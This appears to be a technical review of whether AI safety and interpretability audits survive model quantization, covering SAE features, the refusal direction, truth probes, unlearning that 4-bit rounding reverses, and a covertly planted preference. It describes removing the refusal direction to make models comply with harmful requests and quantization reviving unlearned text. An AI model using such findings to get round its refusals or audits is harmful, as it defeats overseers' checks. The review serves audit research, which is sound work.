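f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f has many more entries than x, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping few features active. Researchers then interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

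Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether such features survive rounding by applying public SAEs trained on two full-precision models, unchanged, to rounded copies of those models. Duan ran both versions of each model on the same tokens (500,000 for Gemma-2-2B and 200,000 for Pythia-70M) and correlated each feature's activations in the two versions. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

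| Bits | Gemma perplexity | Gemma survived | Gemma degraded | Gemma damaged | Pythia survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | 14.5% |

When Gemma was quantized to 7 bits, its perplexity improved even though 18.7% of its active features had degraded. The improvement is weak evidence because the full-precision baseline is suspiciously bad. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 was 459 with short blocks of text and 46 with windows of 2,048 tokens, while Rababah and colleagues measured 11.44 for Llama-3.2-3B. The two models split text into tokens differently, but this difference can hardly explain a fourfold gap. Gemma was probably not running properly, and the same fault may have affected the feature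 measurements.

The 4-bit row probably overstates the damage in a typical deployed copy. Duan used round-to-nearest with one scale per row of each matrix, which raised Gemma's perplexity by 46%. In tests by Chang and colleagues, 4-bit AWQ raised Llama3-8B's perplexity by 7%. The share of features that survive also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95.

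A low correlation could mean that the model has lost the feature or only that the old SAE no longer fits. The correlation ignores changes in a feature's scale, so stretching a feature's activations would not count as damage. If rounding adds noise unrelated to the feature, and ν is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the feature's activations, then

c = 1 / √(1 + ν)

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to ν = 0.23, and 0.5 corresponds to ν = 3. Weak features should therefore fail first, as they did in Gemma at 6 bits, where only 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones once Duan accounted for activation strength.

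Pruning small weights damaged largely the same features as 6-bit rounding. Duan pruned about 16% of Gemma's weights, which gave a perplexity close to that of the 6-bit copy. Of the features lost in at least one copy, 79% were lost in both, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Pruning damaged more features overall, so this overlap means that nearly every feature damaged by rounding was also damaged by pruning. Here, a feature's survival depended more on how weak it was than on whether the weights were rounded or pruned.

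The quantized model may still be able to use the weak features. Later layers process the hidden state with their own weights, and Duan did not test whether activating or removing a degraded feature still changes the output. Training a new SAE on the quantized model would not settle the question, because SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features.

A better test would keep the original features and fit a linear map that predicts each one's full-precision activation from the quantized hidden state. If the map works on new text, the quantized hidden state still contains the information, and the old encoder is failing to extract it. Gupta and colleagues note that a stable count of dead neurons does not establish that individual features are intact.

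### The direction that controls refusal

Audits also rely on directions in the residual stream. Earlier research found that chat models refuse harmful requests largely through one such direction. To find it, researchers subtract the average hidden state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

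*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) repeated this procedure in compressed copies of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to find the direction. In the quantized copies, the best direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original, and its cosine similarity with the original direction was between 0.990 and 0.996. In pruned copies, the cosine similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90. Removing the new direction still weakened refusal, and adding it still caused refusal.

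This is good evidence that mild quantization preserves the direction, but not that 4-bit quantization does. The paper gives a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would mean 8 bits per weight. Chhabra and Khalili also argue that the stable direction explains why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones, but they report attack success rates only for the pruned models.

The cosine can also be near 1 despite a change that matters. Averaging over 128 requests removes most of the noise that affects requests individually, and subtracting the two averages removes any shift that affects all requests alike. Suppose harmful requests average 3 along the refusal direction and harmless ones average −1. If rounding moves every request by −0.8, the averages become 2.2 and −1.8. Their difference is still 4, so the recomputed direction is the same, but every request has moved toward compliance.

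*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) measured such shifts prompt by prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding lowered the position along the 16-bit refusal direction by 0.80 on average when the reply had a forced, compliant opening. The team had predicted this change from the model's behavior. Without the forced opening, however, the position fell further, by 1.42, and behavior did not shift. In Llama-3.2-3B, the copy with doubled rounding error changed its behavior the most, but its position moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. A shift along the refusal direction is therefore a reason to test refusals again, though it is a poor predictor of the result.

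The number of bits alone is not enough to predict whether a finding on the full-precision model holds for the quantized one, so the finding has to be tested on the quantized model. *Silent Alarm* notes that compression can weaken a model's tendency to refuse or unintentionally strengthen it.

### Probes for truth

A probe is a classifier trained on hidden states, for example to distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained a true/false probe for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit AWQ copy. They trained on five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested on a sixth, holding out each topic in turn. In both versions, accuracy rose through the lower layers and leveled off near 100% in the upper ones.

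The distinction between true and false statements remained in the model's activations even when the prompt told the model to lie, though the model often gave false answers. A working truth probe is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer truthfully. The 16-bit models also gave false answers under these prompts, so the result is not evidence that quantization makes models more deceptive, even though the paper's abstract describes quantized models as very susceptible to such prompts.

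When simply prompted for a judgment, the models mostly kept their accuracy at 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on plain statements was 97.2% at 16 bits, 95.1% with AWQ and 96.8% with GPTQ. An audit could still miss a failure confined to certain statements or quantization methods. On statements of the form "both A and B", Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ but was 93.4% with GPTQ.

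Fu and colleagues describe training probes on each model's activations, rather than applying the 16-bit model's probe to the 4-bit model. Their result shows that newly trained probes can still tell true statements from false ones, but an auditor needs to know whether the existing probe still works. It could fail only because its threshold is wrong. Suppose true statements score 1, false ones score −1, and the probe's threshold is 0. If rounding lowers every score by 1.5, the probe labels all the statements false, even though a threshold of −1.5 would separate them.

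Differences between number formats alone have little effect on probes. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points when the numerical precision used for training was varied. The study tested floating-point formats, not low-bit weights, but it gives an idea of how large a difference to treat as noise. A drop of several points after 4-bit quantization would need another explanation.

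### Unlearned text that comes back

Quantization can undo unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge, such as copyrighted text, without retraining the model from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested several unlearning methods on models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

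The table shows verbatim recall of the novels, measured by the overlap between the model's continuation and the real text. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as a rejected answer. Each method also had a safeguard, either a KL penalty that kept predictions on other text close to the original model's or continued training on that other text.

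| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without them | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Unlearning remained effective at 8 bits, but at 4 bits three of the four unlearned models again recited much of the novels. The unlearned models should be compared with the original model at the same precision. By that comparison, the recovery on news articles looks almost complete, since the 4-bit original scored 34.2 and three of the four unlearned models scored between 33.2 and 34.1. GPTQ and AWQ gave similar results to round-to-nearest.

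Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how small the weight changes are. Unlearning uses a low learning rate to protect the model's other abilities, so each weight barely changes, and most round to the same grid value as before. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that after standard unlearning, more than 99.9% of the weights fell on the same 4-bit value as in the original model.

That account is incomplete because the few weights that do cross a rounding boundary move by a whole step. Suppose unlearning increases each of 1,000 weights by 0.01 of a quantization step, and the weights are spread evenly between boundaries. About ten of them will round up to the next value. The total change is still about ten steps, but it now falls entirely on the few weights that happened to be just below a boundary.

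Another possibility is that forgetting is fragile, so any weight change of similar size would bring the knowledge back. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) takes this view and trains the model toward weights where small changes barely affect forgetting. Adding random noise as large as the 4-bit rounding error to an unlearned model would help distinguish the two explanations. If the forgotten text returned, the shared grid values would not be necessary for the effect.

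The proposed remedies make the change larger, put it elsewhere or make it more stable:

- Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with the KL penalty, this lowered 4-bit recall of the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for knowledge the model should keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.
- *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) trains small added matrices and leaves the base weights frozen. With NPO and continued training on Llama-2-7B, this raised the 4-bit usefulness score from 50.17 to 58.10 on the novels. With gradient ascent and the KL penalty, 4-bit recall of the novels stayed near zero.
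- *KUDA* (2026) changes the model's internal representation of the unwanted knowledge and reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports low recall at 4 bits. One of its four scores rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, but a 4-bit model retrained without the text scored 35.4.

These results are encouraging, but an audit that tested forgetting only at 16 bits does not establish that the quantized model has forgotten too. Even if a method usually still works after quantization, auditors need to test the copy that people will use.

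### A preference that changed while its direction survived

In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa studied a preference that a model had picked up indirectly. They told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it continue number sequences. They then trained other copies on those numbers, which made these copies name the panda as their favorite animal, although the sequences contained no mention of any animal. This effect is called subliminal learning. They trained control models on numbers from a neutral copy.

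The team asked for a favorite animal in 50 ways and recorded the average probability of "panda". They compared NF4 with HQQ, which also needs no calibration text, and applied both to the same layers with groups of 64 weights. Each pair below gives results for two training seeds. The last column is for models trained on text that openly stated the preference.

| | Controls | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text |
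|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% |
| 8-bit HQQ | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% |
| 4-bit HQQ | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% |
| 4-bit NF4 | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% |

HQQ strengthened the subliminal preference and NF4 removed most of it, even though their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. An audit of the 16-bit model would have underestimated the preference in the HQQ copy and overestimated it in the NF4 copy.

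The gap between the subliminal models and the controls depended on how the quantization errors were arranged. When Masud and Shefa shuffled the 4-bit HQQ errors within each group of weights, the gap ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its 16-bit value across four shuffles.

Measurements inside the model barely reflected the change in behavior. The paper defines the preference's direction as the average difference between a trained model's hidden state and the base model's at layer 14. This direction kept more than 93% of its strength under both 4-bit HQQ and random noise of the same size, yet HQQ raised the panda probability while the noise lowered it by 1 to 22 points. The paper does not report this direction for NF4, the most dramatic case, so the evidence that behavior changed while the direction survived comes only from HQQ and noise.

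Measuring a direction at layer 14 also cannot detect damage later in the model. Rounding only the output layer to 3 bits lowered the panda probability to between 41% and 42%, although fine-tuning had not changed that layer. The team measured the direction as an average over 200 number prompts, so it could miss errors specific to the questions about animals.

The paper also reports that more than 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning survived both quantizers. But this figure measures only the part of the rounded change that lies along the direction of the original change, so it can be high even when most of the rounded change is noise. In the example with 1,000 weights, it would be 100%, although 990 weights did not change and the rounded change was ten times as long as the original.

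The models trained openly on panda text were much more stable. But they reached the same preference after 9 training steps instead of 342, so their weights had also changed by a different amount. Either subliminal training or the size of the update could therefore have caused the instability. The study shows that such reversals can happen, but it cannot show how often because it covers only one model and one harmless preference.

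### Checking an audit on the deployed weights

The following procedure reuses the original audit's prompts and tools:

1. Use the exact quantized file and the software that will run it. The check should include any compression of the stored keys and values that attention reuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that 3-bit rounding of these values caused an error along the refusal direction of 7.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.91 in Mistral-7B, so a check of the weights alone could miss serious damage.
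2. Rerun the behavioral tests and compare individual answers as well as averages. For a trait learned in fine-tuning, quantize a control model in the same way. For unlearning, include quantized copies of the original model and, if possible, of a model retrained without the unwanted text.
3. Apply the original probes, directions, SAE features and lenses to the quantized model without refitting them. Check the particular features that the audit relied on, since an average over thousands of features can hide the loss of one. Run the 16-bit model in the deployment software to measure the noise floor, and include an 8-bit copy if one is available.
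4. If a reading has changed, adjust only the threshold or offset first. If that fails, refit the whole probe or lens, as described earlier for tuned lenses, and test it on new text.
5. Repeat the interventions. If removing a direction stopped refusals at 16 bits, remove the same direction in the quantized model and compare the size of the effect.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Answers, original readings and interventions all match | Rely on the original audit for this copy |
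| A new threshold restores the reading | Recalibrate the probe, then keep using it |
| Only a full refit restores the reading | Use the new probe and repeat the interventions with it |
| Readings match but answers differ | Discard the behavioral conclusions and test behavior again |
| Refitting fails | Audit the quantized model from the start |

The auditor should decide in advance how close a match has to be. For internal readings, the difference should be no larger than the one between two 16-bit runs, or too small to change the audit's conclusion. For behavior, the limit depends on the audit's claim. If the claim is that the model complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests, the deployed copy has to meet that limit too. Zero failures in 50 requests would not be enough, because the true rate could still be about 6%. It takes about 300 independent requests without a failure to put the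 upper end of a 95% confidence interval at 1%.

If the results match, that justifies relying on the audit only for the copy tested. Changing from HQQ to NF4 reversed the effect on the panda preference, so a new quantization method or group size requires repeating at least the behavioral tests.
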